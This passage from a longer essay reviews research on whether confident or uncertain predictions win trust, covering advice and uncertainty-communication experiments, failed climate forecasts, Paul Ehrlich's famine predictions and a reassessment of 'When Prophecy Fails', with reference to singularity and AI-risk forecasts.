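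*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) followed this up with two more experiments on opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy was enough to explain whom people believed. The researchers concluded that people assume a confident speaker is probably right when they know nothing else, but drop this assumption once they can compare the speaker's confidence with the facts.

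*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on whom preschoolers trust, describes a later study that separated calibration from accuracy. Two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Both then gave further testimony with full confidence. Adults believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong, but children of five and six believed the one who had always been confident. So did adults under *cognitive load* (keeping something else in mind). The study's own summary, in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, also reports that only the adults used calibration. Noticing calibration takes attention, and people skimming the news probably don't give a prediction much.

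### Do listeners check the record?

In these experiments, the researchers told people about the error. Sah and colleagues examined what happens when they have to find out for themselves.

Their first study gave 184 people free information. Participants estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. For each photograph, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their estimate. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each. For the last five, the advice was always correct, but participants received no confidence level or feedback.

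The second study had 377 participants and only five photographs. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and others could pay to find out. The average credibility ratings were:

| What people knew about the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time, first study | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Right every time, second study | 4.41 | 4.27 |
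| Wrong every time, first study | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Wrong every time, second study | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing, second study | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence clearly harmed advisers whom people knew to be wrong. It helped advisers whom people knew to be right, but by less, and in the second study the benefit was small enough to be due to chance. When people didn't know how accurate advisers had been, they preferred confident ones, though they rated them well below advisers who had proved right.

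They were less cautious when they used the advice. Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 1 means all the way. Without feedback, confident advisers moved people by 0.93 on average and unsure ones by 0.60. A speaker can therefore strongly influence people who would report only moderate trust.

Participants who were offered feedback had to give up one lottery ticket for each photograph they checked, when they could earn at most two. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever checked, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. So confident advisers were more persuasive, and fewer people checked their advice. Among people who never checked, confident advisers moved estimates by 0.83 and unsure ones by 0.42. Among those who checked at least once, there was no difference. Checking may not have been the cause, since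 people who chose to check could already have been less impressed by confidence.

Sah and colleagues note that real predictions are often hard to assess because they are vague, heavily conditional or too slow to come true. In their second study, people could check an adviser in seconds for one lottery ticket, and most still didn't. Checking a movement's record takes far longer, so probably even fewer people do it.

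### Saying it and showing it

The witness experiments suggest that confident speakers lose a lot of credibility when an error is exposed, but Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no such penalty in three studies of the status people gain in groups by acting confident. Even after the other members received clear information about how well everyone had performed, overconfident people didn't have lower status than those who had judged their own abilities accurately.

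Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, including Anderson and Moore, tried to explain the conflict in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). They noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, while the overconfident people in the group studies had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture. Perhaps people punish overconfidence only when it is stated in words.

In Experiment 1A, 444 online participants practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces, then chose one of two men as a partner for a round that could win them money. Half of the participants read what each man had said about his own practice round. One was confident he had done better than the vast majority of people, while the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds. One man stretched his arms over the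 neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke timidly. All the participants then learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again.

Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 201 people who guessed ages instead of emotions, and again in Experiment 1B with 311 people and two female candidates. Experiment 2 had 256 students, who either read the statements or questioned the two men in person for a minute each. This time the students learned that both candidates had average scores. The table shows how many people chose the confident candidate, or in Experiment 5 thought the confident adviser was better at the job.

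| Experiment | How the person expressed confidence | Before learning the results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Words | 68% | 40% |
| 1A | Manner | 69% | 67% |
| Repeat of 1A | Words | 59% | 36% |
| Repeat of 1A | Manner | 69% | 66% |
| 1B | Words | 69% | 38% |
| 1B | Manner | 71% | 66% |
| 2 | Words | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | Manner | 66% | 65% |
| 4 | Manner during the test | 83% | 47% |
| 4 | Manner during another task | 77% | 63% |
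| 5 | Words and manner about the decisions | 71% | 42% |
| 5 | Manner about the decisions | 83% | 45% |
| 5 | Manner in silent video | 73% | 56% |

In each of the first four experiments, confident words went from an advantage to a disadvantage after a poor result, while a confident manner kept nearly all its advantage. The poor result still hurt people who had only looked confident. In Experiment 1A, the desirability of the man with the confident manner fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale, but he stayed ahead because the timid man's rating fell too. In the written version, the confident man's rating fell from 4.39 to 2.80, while the cautious man's stayed at 3.19 because he had already said that he'd done badly.

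Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to *plausible deniability*. Someone who says "I did better than most people" has made a claim that their score can disprove. Listeners may infer from a loud voice and spread arms that a person expects to do well, but they can't be sure, because the person hasn't made a specific claim. If the result is poor, the person can deny having been confident.

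Experiment 3 tested whether people believe such denials. Its 462 participants went through the same procedure, but after the poor scores came out, both candidates denied ever having been confident in their ability to guess emotions. On a six-point scale that combined belief in the denial with general trust, participants rated the candidate who had only looked confident 3.63 and the one who had stated his confidence 2.33.

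People might also like a confident manner enough to forgive it when it proves unjustified. Experiment 4 compared this explanation with plausible deniability. In the main analysis, 536 participants saw videos of two men using an iPad, one nodding and moving smoothly and the other hesitating. The researchers told half of the participants that the men were taking the emotion test, and the other half that they were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had done badly on the test. If people forgave a confident manner, it shouldn't have mattered what the men were doing in the videos. But only 47% still chose the confident man when they thought the video showed him taking the test, compared with 63% when they thought it showed him rating products.

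In Experiment 5, 302 students acted as managers and watched two advisers recommend business decisions. One adviser was confident about both of his decisions, while the other, more cautious adviser was confident about only one. Each was right once and wrong once. One group of students watched the videos with sound and read how sure the advisers said they were. A second group only watched the videos with sound. A third watched them without sound, so they couldn't easily tell which decision the advisers looked sure about. When asked who was right about a further decision, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second chose the cautious adviser. In the third group, 57% chose the confident one, too close to an even split to show a real preference.

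These results support the idea that people punish confidence when they know what it was about. It is less clear whether a confident manner can do as much harm as confident words. In Experiment 4, when people thought they had watched the test, the confident man was rated 2.84 and the cautious one 3.00, a difference that could easily be chance. In Experiment 5, the cautious adviser's lead was clear when the confident one had also stated his confidence, but only borderline when he had shown it by manner alone. The two advisers were rated equally after the silent videos, so a confident manner that isn't tied to a particular claim doesn't always keep its advantage either.

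Plausible deniability is a good explanation of why Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found no penalty, but it may not be the only one. They measured status in a group, while the witness experiments measured whether people believed testimony. A group can still admire a confident member while trusting that member's next claim less.

### When the outcome is decades away

None of these experiments involved a movement, or a prediction that took years to come true. Participants judged witnesses, colleagues and advisers, and usually learned about the mistakes within minutes. Any conclusion about predictions for 2045 is therefore an inference, but the experiments suggest that overconfidence benefits a speaker more the longer a prediction remains unresolved.

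Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker who sounds certain gains one extra unit of influence for each year before the outcome is known, and loses ten units if the prediction fails. If the chance of failure is 50%, the expected loss is five units. Ignoring any credit for being right, a speaker whose prediction is settled after one year can expect to lose four units overall, while one whose prediction is settled after thirty years can expect to gain 25. The yearly gain might fade as people get used to the claim. But a speaker who won't be around in thirty years may escape the loss and leave it to the movement's later members.

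Confident speakers may never lose credibility over a prediction that has no date. "The singularity is inevitable" expresses confidence in words, but no particular year can prove it false, so it protects the speaker much as a confident manner does. Whether listeners can check the claim probably matters more than whether the speaker puts confidence into words. Moore and Bazerman describe politicians who protect themselves this way, showing every sign of confidence while avoiding specific commitments. In their example, Joe Biden took less risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth.

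A date removes most of this protection. People will soon be able to compare Kurzweil's confidence about 2029 with the result. If Vinge's more cautious forecast for 2030 fails, the witness experiments suggest that the error should harm his reputation less than it would if he had claimed to be certain. (What has happened to real movements after a failed date is a separate question.)

Some listeners distrust high confidence even before anything has gone wrong, especially when they doubt that the speaker could know so much. In a thesis on eyewitnesses, Lebensfeld cites evidence that learning of poor viewing conditions lowers people's belief in very confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones. A listener who thinks nobody can predict events as far ahead as 2045 might react to a confident prediction in the same way. In a study by Cramer and colleagues, described in Psychiatric News,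 mock jurors found expert witnesses with medium confidence the most credible and those with low confidence the least.

The kind of listener may matter too. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Price and Stone's results, by contrast, suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought may not be the same as questioning a first impression, but the two results make it hard to predict how a thoughtful audience will respond to someone who sounds certain.

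A confident mistake about one claim can also reduce trust in another that has not yet been tested. In the second witness experiment, people stopped preferring the confident witness's account of the accident because of a mistake about something else. A movement that is just as certain about next year's unemployment as about technology in 2045 may therefore lose people's trust in its long-range prediction as soon as unemployment figures prove its short-range one wrong.

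## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Listeners tend to prefer confident speakers until a prediction fails, but speakers who sounded less sure lose less credibility when they turn out to be wrong. An honest forecaster therefore seems to face a trade-off, though it may be milder when the uncertainty is about the event rather than the forecaster's own judgement. "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" reveals doubts about the speaker's judgement. "The Cubs have a 57% chance of winning" means that the game is hard to predict, and a speaker can say it with complete assurance.

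### Unsure speakers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separately tested the effects of advisers saying they were unsure and of advice that expressed uncertainty, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and could earn more by being accurate. Before each prediction, they received advice based on betting markets, so it was always good. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". The advice was either definite ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") or gave a probability or a range of scores. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

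People rated advisers lower for saying they weren't sure, but generally not for giving uncertain advice. They rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" higher than the definite version, according to results quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). The exception was "will probably win", which they rated lower. In one of the last two studies, more than 80% of people chose an adviser who gave an approximate chance over one who gave definite advice.

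This fits the Bovens–Hartmann model, in which plausible claims tend to raise trust. Baseball fans know that games are uncertain, so a forecast that gives a team a 57% chance is easier to believe than a claim to know the winner.

Gaertig and Simmons went too far in concluding that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can advisors afford to give uncertain advice* reports that participants liked probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than ones close to 50%. Most of Price and Stone's students also preferred the adviser who overstated the probabilities. So an adviser may benefit from presenting a 60% chance as 80%, even if presenting an 80% chance as certain brings no benefit. A higher probability is more useful when it is accurate, but listeners who can't check it will also reward an exaggerated one.

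People may approve of advice without acting on it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. In one, people predicted how many points two football teams would score between them, then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points. Some also learned that the model gave a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a cash bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice more, though some of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result didn't depend on how wide the range was, how good the advice was, or whether people knew the adviser's record.

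An interval may persuade people without making them trust the adviser more. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use it to check their own guesses. Someone who guessed 70 points and then sees that the model's interval is 30 to 60 has a reason to give up their guess, even if their opinion of the model hasn't changed.

The researchers also calculated the intervals from real data, such as past games and betting odds. Someone who gives the singularity a 75% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2070 can word the prediction the same way, but has no past cases to base the numbers on. The studies don't show whether listeners would notice the difference.

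### Ranges and vague words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on uncertainty about facts rather than forecasts, with 5,780 people across five experiments, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

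| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no clear difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

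Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments, measuring effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, and the second effect could easily be chance. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and the range had no clear effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But these readers had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians a good deal. Admitting uncertainty did not clearly raise trust in any of the five experiments.

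People who learn that an estimate may be wrong should rely on it less, and a speaker who hedges honestly wants them to. Lower trust in a number therefore doesn't necessarily hurt the speaker. The speaker's credibility suffers only if people also start to doubt the source, and trust in the source fell much less than trust in the number.

The verbal statement may have done more harm because it made people imagine more uncertainty than there was. On average, readers rated the number's uncertainty at 4.14 after seeing the estimate alone, 4.78 after the range, and 5.82 after the verbal statement. The range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, but readers told "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess how wide it was. Another explanation, from van der Bles and colleagues, is that precise figures make an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence.

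A movement can't assume that every range will be as harmless. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range hardly affected trust, but even the doubled range was only about 10% on either side. Nielsen's widest reasonable range for the probability of the singularity ran from 0.2% to 73%. Some listeners would probably take a range that wide as an admission that the speaker doesn't know.

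### Uncertainty without limits

Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) had a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults read scientists' predictions about sea level (De Witte, 2019, *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*). Some read only that it would probably rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Others also read a worst case, and a third group read both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants then read that storm surges, which drive sea water inland, could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways.

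Giving the best and worst cases for sea-level rise, rather than only the estimate, raised the proportion of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Howe's own account of the study, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, adds that these readers also thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem. Giving only the worst case didn't raise trust. One possible reason is that "it could be even worse" sounds more like a warning than an admission of doubt. If so, a movement gets little credit for candour when it admits only that things could be worse than it predicts.

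The statement about storm surges cancelled the gain. The share of people with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower among those who read it after the full range than among those who read only the estimate. About 200 people read each of the six versions, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the evidence that the statement did further harm is weaker than the evidence that it cancelled the gain.

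The statement also introduced a new danger and made the message longer, so the experiment doesn't prove that people objected to unbounded uncertainty. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people react to deeper, more subjective kinds of uncertainty that are hard to quantify.

But if people did object to it, that would be a serious problem for long-range predictions. Climate scientists can give a useful range for the sea level without discussing storms. Someone who predicts a singularity may be able to give a range of dates, but its consequences are unpredictable by definition. People who predict a revolution are in a similar position, because what follows depends on choices that nobody has made yet.

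Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has predictable limits, without overwhelming the public with factors they can't quantify. This is reasonable advice about what to put first when discussing sea level. But a movement that followed it by discussing the date and not the consequences would leave out most of what it doesn't know.

### When experts disagree

Much of the conflict between studies comes from treating different kinds of uncertainty as the same. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 papers, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, by the kind of uncertainty presented to the audience. Some messages mentioned a gap in knowledge, some gave a numerical range or probability, some reported disagreement among experts or studies, and a few mentioned that scientific conclusions can always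 change.

Disagreement had the worst results. Gustafson and Rice's review lists 17 papers in which it had a negative effect, and they report no positive effects. For ranges and probabilities, they report only positive effects or none. The general pattern is fairly clear, though their table contains exceptions to both findings. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In work by Johnson and Slovic on chemical hazards, numerical uncertainty made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert.

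Reporting disagreement doesn't necessarily make people distrust the speaker. Gustafson and Rice counted any drop in belief, intentions or the perceived certainty of scientists as a negative effect. Only four of the 17 papers recorded a drop in the credibility of the message or its source. In many of the others, people saw scientists as less certain, as expected after reading that scientists disagree.

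The more recent *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and supports this distinction. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations but had no clear effect on credibility. Numerical uncertainty also had no clear effect on credibility, but it lowered attitudes by 0.15, which conflicts with the earlier review's finding that it did no harm. Admitting limits to knowledge raised credibility by 0.09. These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen person who heard about disagreement has about a 53% chance of having a less favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

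*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked only at trust in the source. It combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had found no clear effect individually. This is good evidence that any average loss of trust from admitting uncertainty is small.

A speaker who fully describes the evidence for a contested prediction has to mention the disagreement, and it may matter who mentions it first. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, describes a 2022 paper by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty in their own work, while people trusted the study less when outside scientists pointed it out. A movement might therefore do better to present its critics' doubts itself, though describing an opponent's view is different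 from admitting a limitation of one's own research.

Critics may be able to damage trust in a speaker even when they have a conflict of interest. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports that a dissenting source can substantially affect people's trust in a scientist, and that participants took relatively little notice of signs of a conflict of interest.

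### Do supporters and sceptics react differently?

An average effect near zero can also mean that opposite reactions cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that people dislike hedges on evidence that supports their beliefs. If so, a movement's supporters may want it to sound certain, while sceptics may trust it more when it admits doubt.

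Several experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review fit this idea. People who opposed genetically modified organisms became more accepting of proposed uses when the information included scientists' uncertainty. In one experiment on climate change, stating the uncertainty in numbers raised credibility only among doubters, and in another it had stronger effects on Republicans than on Democrats. Disagreement between experts seems to work differently. When people read that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety, supporters of vaccines became more supportive and opponents became less supportive.

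Other experiments found no such differences. Howe's results held regardless of party. Van der Bles and colleagues used immigration, a divisive subject in Britain, for their fourth experiment. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but uncertainty affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. This may be because either side could find support in the figure, which showed that migration from the European Union was still adding to the population but at the lowest level since 2013. An experiment that measures only attitudes to immigration can miss an effect that depends on whether a particular figure supports a person's view.

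If supporters and sceptics do react in opposite ways, a movement that tests its message on its own members will conclude that hedging is a mistake. But sceptics' reactions matter more if the movement wants to gain credibility with outsiders.

A speaker who admits uncertainty can keep more trust if the evidence later changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes how Batteux and colleagues found this with statements about COVID-19 vaccines. An experiment that ends as soon as participants have read a message will miss this benefit.

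### Does advocacy itself lower credibility?

People who make contested predictions usually want something done about them, but scientists have often worried that the public will stop trusting them if they advocate action. Strelich described the earlier evidence as largely anecdotal in *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016). In an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Americans read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to endorsements of particular policies.

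*Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) reports that a scientist's credibility didn't suffer when he called for a strong effort against climate change or for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, but it fell when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. So people seem to have objected to that particular recommendation, not to the fact that a scientist was making one. The Bovens–Hartmann model would predict this if people doubted that nuclear power was a good idea.

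Showing emotion doesn't seem to disqualify a speaker either. *Narratives of hope and concern?* reports that climate scientists can express optimism or pessimism, and tell personal stories, without necessarily losing credibility.

These results are encouraging for advocates, but participants had no history with the fictional scientist and read only one statement. A real advocate repeats a recommendation for years while opponents argue against it. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary on the study, warned that it should not be "mistaken as a green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences. The study also didn't vary how sure the scientist was. Someone who says "I put the risk at 10%, and that is enough to justify this precaution" combines advocacy with uncertainty. The separate findings on each suggest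 that combining them needn't reduce trust much, but they don't test the combination.

### Warnings about AI

Research on warnings about AI has looked more at whether they change people's minds than at whether they affect trust in the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI's risk to human existence, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk if AI development goes ahead unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less.

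This shows that a warning can raise the estimates of people who chose to hear it, at least for the evening. Everyone attended the same event, so the result can't show how a more hedged talk would have affected them. Higher estimates also don't show that people trusted the speaker more, since belief in a claim and trust in the speaker can move in opposite directions.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that covered how different safety arguments changed their views. To learn how admitting uncertainty affects trust in someone who warns about AI, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same warning. One group might hear that the risk is 10%, another that it is 10% but many experts put it below 1%, and a third that nobody can calculate it. Researchers would also have to ask whether people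 believed the speaker's next claim, not just the warning.

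## What happens to movements whose predictions fail?

Besides running experiments, researchers can study real movements, some of which have existed long enough to see their predicted dates pass.

### Forecasts that ran out

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of catastrophe caused by climate change and found 79 since the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none of those had come true. About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of theirs, and other people in less than half.

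Forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty also had more search results online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science, so that non-scientists get more coverage because they sound surer. This is plausible, but search counts can't show whether a forecast got attention for its wording or for who made it. One of the most certain forecasters was the future King Charles III, whose forecasts would have been easy to find online even if he had hedged them.

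The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. This resembles Platt's complaint that AI was always thirty years off, but a constant average doesn't show that individual forecasters kept postponing the date. The forecasts also varied a lot. Even if all 11 early ones had expired by the end of 2020, so had at least 37 of the later ones, so more than half of the later forecasts put the catastrophe 20 years away or less. Some forecasters did postpone the date, though. Rode says Prince Charles repeated his warning of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" with a new date when the old one passed.

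Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, so survivors will see only failures, whatever the risk was. But this excuses only failed forecasts of human extinction. People would have survived the collapse of an ecosystem long enough to notice it.

Rode and Fischbeck worry that repeated failures undermine trust in climate science itself. Many of these forecasts predict both a physical change, such as a rise in sea level, and its effect on people, which also depends on how they adapt. If the predicted effect doesn't occur, the public may blame the science behind the physical prediction. We would expect this from the Bovens–Hartmann model, but Rode and Fischbeck measured forecasts and their visibility, not trust, so they can't show how much trust anyone lost.

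Weather warnings provide more direct evidence. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. People had probably stopped taking cover, although the study measured casualties rather than trust. For hurricanes, however, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found little sign that a needless evacuation in the Carolinas made people less willing to leave before the next storm.

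A failed prediction could damage the credibility of a movement with one large prediction more than that of a weather service, which issues many warnings and gets a good number of them right. The movement has no such successes to offset the failure.

### Paul Ehrlich

Paul Ehrlich, one of the repeat forecasters in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, was a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. In 1968 he published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife, Anne. El Español's *Adiós a Paul R. Ehrlich, el amante de las mariposas* (2026) reports that the couple wanted to call it *Population, Resources and Environment*, but the publisher insisted on a more striking title and on leaving Anne's name off.

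In the prologue to *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He was therefore calling mass famine inevitable in both senses, certain and unavoidable, and he gave it a date.

There were famines in the 1970s, but none on the scale Paul Ehrlich had predicted. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, notes that the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* is more sympathetic and describes the warnings as overstated but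 at least plausible at the time. That may well be right, but it would only have justified saying that mass famine was likely, and Ehrlich said that nothing could prevent it.

Critics also hold Ehrlich to claims he made less firmly. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* lists among his failures a warning that American life expectancy would fall to 42 years by 1980. The figure appears in "Eco-Catastrophe!", his 1969 imagined history of the future, in which a government department announces it. He could fairly say that this was a scenario, but readers who remember a frightening number may forget what kind of text it came from.

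Ehrlich's most famous failure was a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought that resources would become cheaper even as the population grew. In 1980 Ehrlich and his colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) for an imaginary basket worth $1,000. If the basket's price after inflation had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost nearly 58% of its real value.

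The result was weaker evidence than it seemed. Metal prices depend on recessions and new mines as well as on population, and the bet didn't test whether people would starve. The historian Paul Sabin has noted that economists who reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won 63% of the time. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals and publicly accepted the terms, so he had little reason to object when people treated the bet as a test of his judgement.

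These failures damaged Paul Ehrlich's reputation more with some audiences than with others. Stanford Magazine reports that *The Population Bomb* sold 3 million copies, that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times, and that *60 Minutes* still featured him in 2023. In November 2026, eight months after his death, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) complains that the tribute gave the book a single paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

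In *Proč se mýlil Ehlrich, Malthus a další proroci konce světa?* (Lidovky.cz), an entomologist says that Ehrlich just moved the date, and in 2018 was still predicting the collapse of civilisation within decades. The writer finds it remarkable that fellow biologists hardly criticised him in fifty years, and that most criticism came from economists. Hollander's idea of idiosyncrasy credit may explain this. Ehrlich had helped develop a famous theory of how plants and the insects that eat them evolve together, so biologists had good reasons to respect him that economists didn't share.

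Paul Ehrlich's opponents still cite his failed predictions. Rotter (2026) wrote in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That?, that Ehrlich need only have said at some point in the last quarter century that he had been wrong. Other critics have made the same complaint, which suggests that his refusal to admit the error did some additional damage, though people this hostile might not have forgiven him anyway.

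The population movement continued after Ehrlich's prediction failed. Zero Population Growth, which he co-founded in 1968, still exists under the name Population Connection. *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026) calls his book "controversial". A separate group, Negative Population Growth, is less guarded, as the title of its *New NPG Forum Paper Honors Paul Ehrlich's Legacy* (2026) shows.

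Ehrlich's prediction of famines in the 1970s may have had its greatest influence before the decade was over and anyone could check it. Demsas writes that the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation, and that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to help with coercive sterilisation there. It is hard to say how much his book contributed to the sterilisations, because India had run a family-planning programme since 1952.

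Population control later lost much of its support, but this case alone can't show whether the failed forecasts contributed. The coercion in India also discredited the movement, and birth rates fell. Reason notes that fertility is now below replacement level in more than half of all countries, so some people worry about depopulation instead.

### How believers respond

Members of a movement have more to lose than outsiders when a prediction fails, because they may have given up jobs or friends for it. The best-known study of what they do next is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her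 followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

According to the book, the group had done little to win converts before the date. When no saucers came, Martin received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers then contacted the newspapers they had been avoiding. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who are deeply committed to a belief and have others around them who share it may hold on to it after it fails and try harder to convert people. Festinger made the group a leading example of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

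*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' recently unsealed archival notes to dispute nearly all of this. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin told an observer that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits. Her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

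Kelly also found that the book described similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruitment. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to appear, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the psychologists presented this as energetic recruitment.

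The researchers also influenced what they observed. The group believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual status. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone.

The belief didn't last either. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, and none of those volumes contains a defense of the prediction.

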